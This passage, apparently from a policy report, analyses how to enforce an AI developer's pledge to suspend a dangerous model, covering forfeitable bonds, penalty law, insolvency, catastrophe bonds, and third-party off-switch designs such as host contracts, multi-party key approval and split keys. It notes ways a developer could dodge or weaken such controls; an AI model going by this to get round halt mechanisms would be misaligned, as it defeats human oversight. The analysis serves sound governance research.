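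A bank guarantee would be cheaper. The bank promises to pay if the developer breaches, and charges a fee. At an assumed 1% a year, the fee on $9 billion would be $90 million a year. The developer still faces the full loss as long as the bank can recover the money from it afterwards. Banks will probably charge financially weak companies much more, or refuse them, because recovering the money would be harder.

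Patell and Guest suggest computing hardware as collateral. A state could keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its pledge. A developer could do the same with its own chips. Because the developer could keep using the chips, pledging them would cost less than tying up cash. Seizing them would also remove some of the hardware that might be used for a breach. But chips lose value as better ones appear, and the developer would have to trust the host with them.

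The cost also depends on how long the deposit lasts. Patell and Guest warn that a state could wait until it had its resources back and then do what it had promised not to do. Similarly, a developer whose bond expired after two years could postpone a dangerous release until the third. The deposit therefore has to last as long as the pledge, and the developer has to give long notice before withdrawing it. If the notice period is a year, the developer pays another $720 million after deciding to leave.

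### When the developer outgrows its bond

A forfeit fixed in dollars deters a developer less as the developer grows, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. This also makes a bond hard to size, because a sum large enough to bind a developer with vast wealth from AI could be too large for anyone to agree to now.

AI companies can outgrow a fixed bond well before anything so dramatic happens. Small (2026), in *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at roughly $14 billion a few weeks before early March 2026. It reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and $81 billion at the end of October, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The table shows what would happen if the invented developer signed its pledge in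 February and its daily gain then grew at the same pace.

| 2026 | Anthropic's annualised revenue | Invented developer's gain per day | Bond needed at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | $60 million | $9 billion |
| May | $47 billion | $201 million | $30 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | $347 million | $52 billion |

By May, a forfeit of $100 million a day would equal only half of the developer's daily gain, so it could not deter a breach even with a perfect inspector and a holder that always paid out. A bond negotiated over several months might be too small by the time the parties signed it.

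One fix is to set the forfeit as a share of revenue instead of a dollar amount. If the hypothetical developer had revenue of $120 million a day in February, its $100 million forfeit would become 83% of a day's revenue. Revenue is a good index because companies already report it and auditors check it, but it can move differently from the gain from breaking the pledge.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its revenue for each dollar of computing fell to $1.70. That ratio had been about $2.08 in the second quarter. Revenue less computing costs therefore rose by roughly 14%, from about $66 million to $75 million a day. A bond tied to revenue would have grown about three times as fast as this measure of the gain from breaking a pledge.

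An index based on profit would have worse faults. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. A formula based on revenue less computing costs would have set its bond at zero, although the company had strong reasons to keep its models running, since it had already paid for its chips and its market was growing very fast. Companies can also shift profit between periods more easily than revenue. For a developer with large fixed costs, revenue is probably the safer choice, even if it sometimes sets the bond too high.

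Any index also lags. Small reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $14 billion to $19 billion within weeks, so a bond adjusted every quarter could fall well behind. Monthly adjustment would help, but the developer would have to keep adding money. In the table, the bond grows by $21 billion between February and May. A company growing that quickly usually wants its cash for chips and staff, and might miss payments. The contract would have to count a missed payment as a breach in itself.

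The developer could deposit its own shares, which would rise in value as the company did. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Prothom Alo reports for Anthropic's stock-market debut, a $9 billion bond would be about 0.6% of the company. If AI made the company ten times as valuable, the bond would be worth $90 billion without any new payment. But news of the trigger event would probably cut the share price just when the bond had to deter a breach. The holder could ask for a larger stake to compensate. If the company forfeited the shares, its existing shareholders would bear the cost.

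*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a windfall clause, under which AI developers commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. In its mathematical model of companies racing to build powerful AI, firms benefited from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and joined more often when the race was more dangerous. They rarely wished to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals were. This suggests that companies may accept a percentage of profits more readily than a fixed sum, because they pay little unless they become rich. But a company owes the money under a windfall clause whether or not it behaves well, so the clause doesn't deter a breach. The amount of a bond would have to rise with profits, and its forfeiture would have to depend on the company's conduct.

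Revenue also excludes gains that never appear in the accounts. If a halted model could speed up work on its successor, the managers might value a month of secret use far more than a month of sales. Patell and Guest speculate that a state could put up things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, but a company has few of those. When the main reason to break the pledge is strategic, there may be no practical bond large enough, and a device that prevents the model from running would be a better choice.

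### Experiments with forfeitable deposits

The deterrence condition assumes that people weigh the expected loss against the gain. Economists have tested forfeitable deposits on individuals, most often smokers. The best-known trial, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010), offered randomly chosen smokers a savings account. Those who accepted deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and its breakdown product, cotinine. They got their money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity.

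Of the smokers who received the offer, 11% accepted. The whole offered group, including those who refused, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. The difference persisted in surprise tests after a year, long after the deposits had ended.

If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it raised their quit rate by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11). That is a large effect, but 66% of those who signed still failed to quit, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Out of every 100 smokers who received the offer, about four signed and quit, seven signed and lost their money, and 89 never signed.

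J-PAL also notes that some clients had frequent contact with the people who collected the deposits, and that the trial could not show how much of the effect came from that contact. Giné and colleagues disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a website that offers commitment contracts, and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

Other evidence suggests that deposits work for some people but that few want them. *Behavioral Economics and Tobacco Control*, a review of research on smoking, found that deposit contracts had produced higher sustained abstinence than usual care but had been little tested. *Investigating Rewards and Deposit Contract Financial Incentives for Physical Activity Behavior Change*, a randomised trial with a smartphone app, offered some participants financial incentives to meet daily step goals over 20 days. They met about five more daily goals than participants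 without an incentive. Fewer people took up deposits of their own money than ordinary rewards, and the deposits worked neither better nor worse than the rewards. Describing the money as a possible loss made the incentive less effective than describing it as a gain, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

The parallel with AI companies is limited. A urine test is cheap and hard to dispute, whereas proof that a model has stopped is expensive and open to dispute. Smokers who relapse lose their own money, but managers who restart a model mostly lose their shareholders' money and may keep bonuses based on the sales. A developer could make its executives bear more of the loss by putting some of their pay into the bond.

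In other ways a company should respond to a bond more predictably than a smoker does, because its finance staff can compare q × f with g and it has no nicotine addiction that can overwhelm a sensible plan. But those staff will also notice when the bond is too small, so the trials are a poor guide to how large a developer's bond should be. The trials' low acceptance rates are more relevant, since managers who doubt they will need restraining have the same reason to refuse a bond as confident smokers.

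### What posting a bond tells outsiders

Posting a bond does not prove that a developer has good intentions. Suppose an honest developer and a dishonest one each post $9 billion, with a 5% chance of the trigger event. The honest one intends to halt if the event occurs, at an expected cost of $270 million. The dishonest one intends to keep running and expects to lose 0.05 × 0.6 × $9 billion, which is also $270 million. Both pay the same to tie up the money and receive the same benefits from signing, so posting the bond is equally worthwhile for either.

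Raising the bond would not separate honest from dishonest developers either. With an $18 billion bond, the dishonest developer would also plan to halt, because halting would be cheaper. A bond that large makes the developer's intentions matter less, which is more useful than revealing them. With a bond of only $1 billion, a dishonest developer that ran the model for the full 90 days would earn $5.4 billion and expect to lose $0.6 billion, so it could gain a reputation for caution and treat the forfeit as a fee.

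A developer's willingness to post a bond reveals how likely it thinks the trigger event is. With a 1% chance of the event, the expected cost of the halt is $54 million, and with a 20% chance it is $1.08 billion. Developers that expect never to halt will therefore be the first to sign. That can be good news if their models are weak or their safeguards strong, but it can also mean that they have not looked for the danger or expect to influence the test. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if an independent tester decides whether the trigger event has happened. A refusal to sign is also hard to interpret, because a careful company may simply lack the cash.

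*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) questions the focus on commitments. It argues that everyone wants the benefits of making a commitment without having to follow through, and that outsiders may find it hard to judge whether a developer has kept a complex technical promise. It suggests that it may be more useful to ask how to assess a company's trustworthiness without relying on its explicit promises. This is reasonable advice before a trigger event, when a developer's record on smaller matters is the only evidence. But a good record is weak protection when the developer would gain $60 million by breaking its promise.

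The developers most likely to need a halt have the best reason to refuse a bond. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models an AI race in which companies that commit to safe behaviour and then break their word may face a sanction that slows their development, while companies that never commit may take the same risks without punishment. The paper calls the second kind of conduct "honest" unsafe behaviour. A voluntary bond does not affect such companies unless they lose something by refusing it. Large customers and insurers could make a bond a condition of doing business, and rivals could agree to post bonds with one another. For the invented developer, signing would have to be worth more than the $720 million a year it costs to tie up the money plus the $270 million expected cost of halting.

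## Who holds the money and when the law lets them pay it out

The $9 billion bond is based on the assumption that the holder pays out in 75% of proven breaches. If the holder always paid, q would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and a bond of $6.75 billion would be enough. If the holder paid in only half of proven breaches, the developer would have to post $13.5 billion. How often the holder pays depends mostly on the legal form of the bond, the rule against contractual penalties and bankruptcy law.

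### Four ways to hold the money

The beneficiary in the table below is the party entitled to claim the forfeit.

| Instrument | Whose money pays the forfeit | What releases it | Likely speed | How the developer can resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | The developer's | Both sides' signatures or a ruling, unless the contract accepts a certificate | Days with a certificate, months or years with a lawsuit | Refuse to sign |
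| Standby letter of credit | A bank's, which then bills the developer | Documents that match the letter | About a week | Ask a judge to find fraud |
| Surety bond | An insurance company's, which then bills the developer | Proof that the developer broke the pledge | Months or longer | Supply the surety with defences |
| Collateral in a special-purpose company | Whoever supplied the collateral | An event defined in the company's contracts | Days for a measured event, years for a court judgment | Dispute the event, or define it narrowly at the start |

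In an escrow, the developer pays cash to a bank or trust company, which keeps it in a separate account. In the business sale behind the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), for example, the buyer agreed to put $31.5 million of the price into escrow, to be released in four instalments as a restructuring took effect. Escrow agents dislike judging disputes, so they usually ask for both parties' signatures or an order from a court or arbitrator. A developer accused of a breach could refuse to sign, so the contract can instruct the agent to pay on a certificate from the Monitor and leave the developer to sue for a refund.

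With a standby letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the beneficiary when it receives certain documents, such as the Monitor's signed statement that the model ran on a given day. The bank checks that the documents match the letter's terms, not whether the statement is true. Under Article 5 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted with variations, the bank has at most seven business days to decide whether to pay. The developer can ask a judge to block payment by arguing that the documents are forged or the claim is a serious fraud, but judges rarely agree. These letters often run for a year and renew automatically, so the beneficiary needs the right to draw the whole sum if the bank declines to renew.

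A surety is a company that guarantees another party's obligation. It owes money only if the developer actually broke the pledge, and it can raise most of the developer's own defences, so it will investigate before paying. In coal mining, a regulator may let the surety restore the land instead of paying, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a study by GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress. *Reclaiming Coal Mines*, an advocacy briefing on Virginia, notes that insurers there have an indefinite period to choose whether to restore the land or pay, and suggests a limit of one year. A surety for an AI pledge could not halt the developer's model, so it could only pay, but it would still want time to examine the Monitor's evidence.

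A special-purpose company exists only to hold collateral and pay it out on stated terms. The developer or investors transfer safe assets, such as government debt, to the company, and a trustee releases them when the event in the contract occurs. The company costs more to set up than an escrow account, but it can sell securities to investors and keeps the collateral separate from the developer's other property.

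### When someone else bears the loss

A forfeit deters the developer only to the extent that the developer bears it. If s is the share of the loss that ends up with the developer, the deterrence condition becomes:

s × q × f ≥ g

Banks and sureties normally insist on reimbursement, so s, the share of the forfeit that the developer bears, stays close to 1 as long as the developer can pay them back. If the hypothetical developer buys insurance that covers 80% of any forfeit, s falls to 0.2, the forfeit has to rise from $100 million to $500 million a day, and the 90-day bond has to reach $45 billion. If the insurer covers everything, no forfeit is large enough to deter a breach. The developer still pays a premium, but it owes the premium whether or not it breaks the pledge, so the premium is what Fearon calls a sunk cost and does not tie the developer's hands.

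An insurer with $9 billion at stake would have good reason to inspect the developer closely, and might do it better than a charity or a government agency. It would also probably refuse to cover a deliberate breach. That would help, because a policy limited to accidents and false alarms would protect an honest developer but still leave the developer to pay for a deliberate breach. The parties might argue for years about whether a breach was deliberate, so the policy should reimburse the developer afterwards and never delay payment to the beneficiary. The pledge should also require the developer to disclose any insurance or financial contract that would reimburse it.

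### The rule against penalties

Courts in the United States and England will not enforce a contract term they classify as a penalty. The rule developed around bonds much like this one. By the early 16th century, English creditors commonly made debtors sign bonds for a fixed sum, which the debtor owed unless he performed some other duty. The sum could be much larger than the creditor's loss, and the creditor did not have to prove any. Judges in the courts of equity, which softened the strict common law, began to limit these creditors to their actual losses. Parliament brought similar procedures into the common-law courts in 1696 and 1705.

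American courts still compare the agreed sum with the loss. Under section 356 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, the parties may fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. The same section makes a penalty in a bond unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss caused by failure to meet the bond's condition, so the beneficiary can still recover its actual loss.

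This is a serious problem for a suspension pledge. The invented developer's forfeit of $100 million a day is based on the developer's gains and how often it expects to escape paying, not on anyone's loss. If the company secretly uses the model for ten days of research, it owes $1 billion under the contract, but the beneficiary may have lost nothing it can prove. In one older American case, a city proved breaches of a $5,000 bond and won a judgment for six cents. A dissenting judge objected that a city could rarely show losses of its own, because the public suffers the damage.

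New York courts have been strict about when they enforce agreed damages. In *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance* (1974), the New York Court of Appeals refused to let a city collect a $100,000 bond that developers had posted to secure the timely completion of six buildings. Nothing in the record tied the $200-a-day charge, or the total, to any likely financial harm, according to LexPlug's *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance*, a summary of the case. In 2020 the same court, with three judges dissenting, refused to award more than $1 million in agreed damages against a tenant that had owed its landlord $175,000, as the New York Appellate Digest's *Under the Terms of the Surrender Agreement the Tenant Owed the Landlord* (2020) reports.

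English courts give the parties more room. In the *Cavendish* case, Talal El Makdessi and a fellow shareholder had sold 47.4% of an advertising group for up to $147.5 million. If Makdessi competed with the group, he would lose later instalments of the price and have to sell his remaining shares at a reduced price. The UK Supreme Court upheld both terms. Lords Neuberger and Sumption wrote that a deterrent is not inherently penal. They held that a term is a penalty if it imposes a detriment on the party in breach that is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other side in having the promise kept, and that simply punishing the party in breach is not a proper interest. When well-advised parties of similar bargaining power negotiate a contract, they wrote, judges should start from a strong presumption that the parties know best what is legitimate.

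The same judgment upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park. According to Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*, the court accepted the charge, although it went beyond any loss, because it kept spaces free for shoppers and paid for running the scheme. Keeping a dangerous model switched off looks at least as legitimate an interest. But the beneficiary has to hold that interest itself, and a court would look closely at whether $9 billion was proportionate to it. A customer whose patients or power stations depend on the halt has a much better claim than a charity that signed the contract only to receive the money.

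#### Ways to answer the rule

The parties can prepare for a challenge when they sign by choosing a beneficiary who would actually suffer from a breach, recording why the harm is hard to estimate, and explaining how they set the daily figure. They can also choose English law and courts, although an American judge might hesitate to enforce an English judgment against assets in the United States. Some continental European countries have a gentler version of the rule. The Council of Europe recommended in 1978 that judges be able to reduce an excessive sum, which would leave part of the bond in force.

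Some drafters would remove the promise to suspend. In English law the rule against penalties applies only to payments for breach, so a contract could instead allow the developer to run the model during the 90 days for a fee of $100 million a day. Lords Neuberger and Sumption accepted that such wording can matter, but noted that judges look at the substance of a term and not its label. Australia's High Court held in 2012 that a payment can be a penalty even without a breach. Removing the promise also weakens the pledge, because a developer that pays the fee has kept its contract, so nobody can accuse it of breaking its word or ask a judge to order a halt.

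In another design, the developer would pay $9 billion outright to a trust, which would pay back $100 million for each day of the halt that the Monitor confirmed. English judges have distinguished money paid outright from money deposited as security, but this design too could fail if a judge decided that the payment was really a deposit. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries, would not let the seller keep a 25% deposit in a Jamaican land sale where the customary deposit was 10%.

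The rule still applies with a letter of credit, but the developer has to sue instead of the beneficiary. The bank pays the beneficiary within days, and the developer must then ask a court to order the return of any excess. This helps the beneficiary, because the developer goes without the money throughout the case.

A statute is the surest way around the rule against contract penalties. In *Matter of Ann-Par Sanitation, Inc. v Town of Brookhaven*, a New York appeals court said such penalties are barred "in the absence of statutory authority". A legislature could authorise an agency to take a bond from AI developers and set a daily forfeit based on their gains. But a purely private pledge would then need a law behind it, making it less appealing as a quick alternative to regulation.

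### Who should receive the forfeit

Deterrence depends on the developer losing the money, whoever receives it, but the choice of recipient matters if the recipient can influence whether a forfeit happens. Suppose the bond is $109 million a day, which is enough to deter a breach when an honest developer wrongly loses it on 5% of days. If the recipient's lawyers manage to double that rate to 10%, the recipient can expect another $490 million over 90 days. Halting would then cut the developer's daily chance of forfeit from 60% to only 10%, saving it about $55 million a day. That is less than the $60 million a day it earns by running the model, so the bond would no longer deter a breach.

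Victims have the best moral claim to the money, and paying them fits the rule against penalties because the money compensates for a loss. But running a halted model for a week may not injure anyone identifiable, and anyone it does injure may need years to prove it. Victims waiting for compensation might also accept a settlement that lets the developer go back to earning.

A charity can receive the money quickly, as charities did in the smoking trial of Giné and colleagues. It suffers no loss from a breach, so its claim is weak under section 356. If it also campaigns on AI safety, the developer will say the charity alleges breaches to raise funds. If it relies on the developer for donations, it may keep quiet about breaches. The developer might also pick a cause its executives already meant to support, in which case the forfeit would partly replace their own gifts. stickK.com lets users name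 an organisation they oppose, which makes the loss hurt more. But few companies would want to fund an opponent on this scale, and the opponent would be a hostile claimant.

The state can collect under a statute and has public inspectors and courts, but it is also tempted both to demand too much and to enforce too little. According to LexPlug, the court in the City of Rye case worried that cities could attach large penalty bonds to building permits when developers were in no position to bargain. A government also collects taxes from a successful AI company and may see it as a national asset, so officials might prefer not to enforce a pledge. Rival AI developers would have the strongest motive to allege a breach, which is a problem for mutual pledges.

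Whoever receives the money should have no part in finding the breach. The Monitor can earn the same fee whatever it reports, and the bank or trustee can pay on the Monitor's report without consulting the recipient. A contract might require payment of proven losses first, with the remainder going to a public fund. That would need a statute in places like New York, because the remainder exceeds the loss.

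### What insolvency does to the money

When an American company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops its creditors from collecting from its property without the court's permission. The stay can apply to money in escrow because the developer still has a right to recover the deposit if it keeps the pledge. Its other creditors can argue that this right, or the cash itself, belongs to them, and a payout may have to wait for a judge.

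A letter of credit usually holds up better, because the bank pays with its own money and then seeks repayment alongside the developer's other creditors, unless it has taken collateral. A surety bond has the same advantage, but the surety can also become insolvent. GAO found that this had happened to a surety with $760,000 of bonds on four Alabama mines, and that the state had collected only $127,000 by May 2017. Alaska had collected nothing on a forfeited $150,000 bond because the surety was bankrupt. Collateral in a special-purpose company should be out of the creditors' reach if the company is genuinely separate and the developer was solvent when it transferred the collateral.

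In a US bankruptcy liquidation, a claim for a penalty also ranks behind ordinary unsecured debts to the extent that it exceeds the claimant's actual loss, and the trustee can cancel a security interest that supports such a claim. A $9 billion forfeit designed to deter is an obvious candidate for this treatment. A term that forfeits the bond simply because the developer has filed for bankruptcy would probably be unenforceable too.

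Insolvency weakens deterrence even before a company files for bankruptcy. If a company is about to fail, its shareholders have little left to lose. The $9 billion would go to creditors if it weren't forfeited, whereas the model's earnings might keep the company alive. A halt makes this situation more likely, since it removes $60 million a day of earnings while the developer's contracts for chips may continue. The beneficiary then faces a difficult choice, because enforcing the pledge could destroy the company that is supposed to honor it. American mining regulators have faced that choice for years.

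### How mine clean-up bonds decayed

A 1977 US federal law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to post some form of bond before they start mining. The bond must cover what a regulator would spend to restore the land if the company did not. It is therefore closer to compensation than to a penalty, but the law is one of the largest tests of what happens to bonds over decades.

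GAO reported that state and federal regulators held about $10.2 billion of these bonds in 2017. Surety companies backed $7.8 billion, and companies had deposited collateral for another $1.2 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion was in self-bonds, in which a mining company promises to pay from its own funds without depositing collateral. A company could qualify to self-bond with a net worth of $10 million, and its self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.

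Self-bonds fail when regulators need them. Three of the largest American coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, with about $2 billion of self-bonds between them. Regulators had trouble predicting these bankruptcies because the accounts companies submitted covered past finances, a healthy subsidiary could have a failing parent, and a state might not know how much a company had self-bonded elsewhere.

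A regulator can end up suspending its own rule, as Wyoming did with one mining operator. In 2015 the state ruled that the company could not go on self-bonding and told it to put up other security in place of its $411 million promise. The operator went bankrupt without doing so. Officials judged that it was more likely to restore the land if it kept earning money, so they let it continue mining without a valid bond. In return the state gained a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the original sum. The operator replaced the bond some 17 months after the order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement. Savage (2022), an environmental advocate, told a House hearing that regulators are still reluctant to use all their powers for fear of pushing companies into insolvency.

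Some bonds backed by real money also fell short. Companies forfeited more than 450 between July 2007 and June 2016. State and federal officials told GAO that the money was enough in about 52% of cases and too little in about 22%, and that they did not yet know about the rest. These are shares of cases, not dollars, and they exclude the pools some states use to supplement smaller individual bonds. Some shortfalls arose because companies departed from their mining plans, or because water pollution appeared that had not been included when the bond amounts were set.

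Regulators can ask for more money when costs rise, but they often ask too late. After a 2014 review, Utah asked a mine operator to add about $195,000 to its $445,000 bond. The operator had already stopped mining and filed for bankruptcy, and it never paid the increase, though the state expected the original bond to be enough. In 10 of 23 states, federal reviewers in 2010 could not confirm that all the bonds they sampled were adequate. Pennsylvania had calculated some bonds using the wrong excavation size, and Kentucky had left out the cost of moving equipment to the site.

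The pools, which collect fees from many companies and pay when one of them fails, can also run short, because fees can stay low for political reasons and failures can come close together. *Reclaiming Coal Mines* cites a 2021 estimate by Appalachian Voices, an environmental group, that Virginia's bonds cover 39 to 47% of the state's clean-up costs. ProPublica's *West Virginians Could Get Stuck Cleaning Up Coal Industry Messes* found that West Virginia officials had received warnings about the state's fund for 40 years, and that the fund had fallen to $15 million, its lowest level in more than two decades.

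Reform has been slow. The federal mining office advised states in 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds, then withdrew the advice after a presidential order on energy. GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress abolish self-bonds, but reported in February 2026 that Congress had not passed a law to do so. Virginia no longer accepts self-bonds, but it still held about $25 million of old ones in 2017.

Coal is an imperfect comparison because the industry is declining and most of its bonds cover a cost that arrives when a mine closes, whereas an AI developer would be halting a product at the height of its earnings. The developer's bond is more likely to fail by becoming too small for the company. But an AI company would have the same reasons as a coal company to ask for a self-bond in place of cash, and it could point to a much larger net worth. If a regulator agreed, payment of the forfeit would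 depend on the company's finances on the day of the breach.

### AI risk bonds and AI catastrophe bonds

Two recent proposals call for selling bonds to investors to cover harm caused by AI. These are ordinary financial bonds, which investors buy expecting their money back with interest.

Under the proposal for AI risk bonds, a developer defines a bad outcome, such as its system departing from its stated safety policies and causing harm. Investors buy the bond, and their money goes into escrow. If the outcome occurs, some or all of the money goes to compensate the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back with a return. Independent auditors rate the developer's risk management, and investors who see more danger demand a higher return.

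The proposal includes a small mathematical model. Let p be the probability that the event occurs and the investor loses everything, r the return per dollar on a safe asset, R the return on the bond if nothing goes wrong, and a the investor's dislike of risk. Investors will hold both assets only if the two give them the same expected satisfaction:

(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

With a safe return of 4% (r = 1.04) and a = 1, the bond has to return about 7.8% if p is 2% and nearly 27% if p is 10%. A developer can pay less by making its system safer, which lowers p, or by explaining the system better, which makes investors worry less about extreme outcomes.

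A weakness of the proposal is that the developer writes the definition of the bad outcome, so it can also lower p by choosing a definition so narrow that it almost never applies. Investors lose money only when the event occurs, so they should like narrow definitions, though the proposal assumes they would punish ones that are too narrow. Only the auditors would have a reason to object. The developer can't spend the investors' money while it is in escrow, so the return it pays them is in effect an insurance premium. A company that finds the premium too high can choose not to issue a bond.

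*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds, modelled on those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. The developer sets up a special-purpose company that holds investors' money as collateral, and the developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. The essay assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want four to six times that on top, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14%. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The money could be paid out on the basis of a court award, a measured event or total losses across the industry. Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge that fell as its score on an independent safety index improved.

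Neither bond would enforce a suspension pledge. If the invented developer's trigger event occurs and the developer runs the model for the full 90 days, but nobody suffers a harm that the bond covers, the investors keep their money and the developer keeps its $5.4 billion. If the developer halts on time but the model has already caused a disaster, the bond pays out even though the company kept its word. In both cases the capital at stake belongs to the investors, so s is close to zero. Covering $9 billion this way would cost $900 million to $1.26 billion a year, more than the $720 million cost of tying up the same sum as a deposit, and would give the developer no extra reason to halt.

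The surcharge comes closest to deterring the developer, but it is far too small. Even if breaking the pledge added 10 percentage points to the coupon on $500 million of cover, the developer would pay an extra $50 million a year, which is less than it earns from the model in a day.

The proposals would work well for compensating victims of an AI disaster, who need money from a source that will still be solvent. A fully funded special-purpose company would provide that, and a payment measured by the victims' losses is much less likely to be unenforceable under the rule against penalties. A developer could therefore use both arrangements, with investors funding the compensation and the developer's own money securing the halt.

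The AI Frontiers essay suggests that a measured event might move funds into escrow at once, but that the final payment might wait until a court confirms liability. Under a suspension pledge, the Monitor's finding could likewise move each day's $100 million out of the developer's reach immediately, while an arbitrator decides within a fixed period who should receive it.

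## Technical ways to give a third party the off switch

A bond only makes a breach expensive, but a trigger holder could prevent one if the model needed something that the holder controlled.

The holder needs a right to demand a halt, given by a contract or a statute, and the ability to cause one through control over a server, a password or a key. If it has only the right, it has to ask the developer to stop and sue if the developer refuses, while the model keeps earning $60 million a day. A holder that has control without the right may be afraid to use it, because the developer could claim each day's lost earnings from the holder.

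Perez also studied 1,400 AI incidents, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis had no usable stop, and in four out of five of those the missing element was legal, not technical. For a suspension pledge, the technical part is probably harder, because the contract supplies the legal authority but the off switch has to work against a developer that may no longer want to stop.

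Parties other than the developer can often stop a model too. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given level, from the chips to the network. The intervention owner may be a cloud company or a chip maker.

The table lists five designs, from weakest to strongest. They differ most in what happens when the holder does nothing.

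| Design | State in 2026 | Time to take effect | If the holder vanishes | If a thief gets the holder's credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the host | Hosts already suspend accounts | Minutes to hours after notice | The model keeps running | The thief can halt the model |
| Approval by several parties before a start | No prototype with outside approvers | At the next restart | Running copies continue, but new ones cannot start | The thief can approve a start if the stolen keys are enough |
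| Expiring permission | Common in cloud software, untried with an outside holder | When the current permission ends | The model stops | The thief can keep the model running |
| Encrypted weights | Key services on sale, protection across many chips immature | At the next restart, or when a permission ends | Nobody can load the model without a backup key | The thief can unlock any copy of the file |
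| Chip licences | Published designs only | When the current licence runs out | The chips stop | The thief can license chips without limit |

### A contract with the host

The simplest design is a three-way contract between the developer, the cloud company that hosts the model and the trigger holder. Banks already sign similar contracts with lenders and borrowers, agreeing to follow the lender's instructions about the borrower's account without asking the borrower.

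The parties first list the servers and accounts that run the model. After the trigger event, the holder sends the host a signed notice. The host confirms that the notice is genuine, for example by calling a number fixed in advance, but does not judge whether the event happened. It then cuts off the listed servers and keeps them off until the 90 days end.

Giving a third party the off switch needs a contract, a contact list and regular drills, but hardly any new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates account suspension as deployable now. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the AI systems are confined to data centres.

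The list of servers matters because a host can disconnect anything from one chip to a whole site. Suspending the developer's account would also stop products that the pledge does not cover. An impostor who sent a false notice in the holder's name could cost the hypothetical developer $2.5 million an hour until someone discovered the fraud, which is a good reason for the telephone check.

If the holder closes down or cannot be reached on the day of the trigger event, no one notifies the host and the model keeps running, so the contract should name a deputy. A larger weakness is that the developer may have an account with another cloud company, perhaps abroad, or run its own data centres, where there is no outside host to instruct. The pledge can require the same contract with every host, but the holder will know only about the hosts that the developer discloses.

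### Approval from several parties

In the next design, nobody can start the model without outside approval. Each approver has a private signing key. To load the model onto a server, the developer sends the approvers a request that identifies the model and the machine. They sign the request, and the start-up software loads the weights only after checking the signatures.

Software companies often require a second engineer to approve a release, but approval by an outside party is much less developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examines proposals to require several parties' signatures before a large training run and rates them as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear who would choose the approvers, how they would manage their keys, what would happen if one did not answer, and how much delay approval would add. Requiring approval to start a finished model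 would raise the same questions much more often, because a busy service constantly starts new copies.

A common solution is to require signatures from two of three approvers. If all three had to sign, one lost key would block the model, and if one signature were enough, the developer would need only one accomplice.

#### How a split key works

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a key in 1979. Suppose the secret key is the number 7. Someone draws the line 7 + 3x, which has the value 7 at x = 0, and gives three holders its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, so their shares are 10, 13 and 16.

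Any two holders can recover the line. The first and third know that it rises from 10 to 16 over two steps, so its slope is 3. Going back one step from 10 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. The lines 4 + 6x and 9 + x also do, so the secret could be 4 or 9.

With ordinary numbers, a first holder who knows that the slope is a positive whole number can work out from the share alone that the secret is less than 10. Real schemes prevent this by choosing the slope at random and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. With the prime 17, the three shares are still 10, 13 and 16, but a share of 10 now fits every secret from 0 to 16 equally well. For example, a secret of 12 fits with a slope of 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. Actual keys use primes with dozens of digits,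 so guessing the secret is infeasible.

Real schemes also let the holders check that their shares are consistent and replace them periodically without changing the secret. If the holders move to the line 7 + 5x, the new shares are 12, 0 and 5 (again taking remainders after dividing by 17). A thief who stole the first holder's old share and the second holder's new one would compute 3 instead of the secret, 7.

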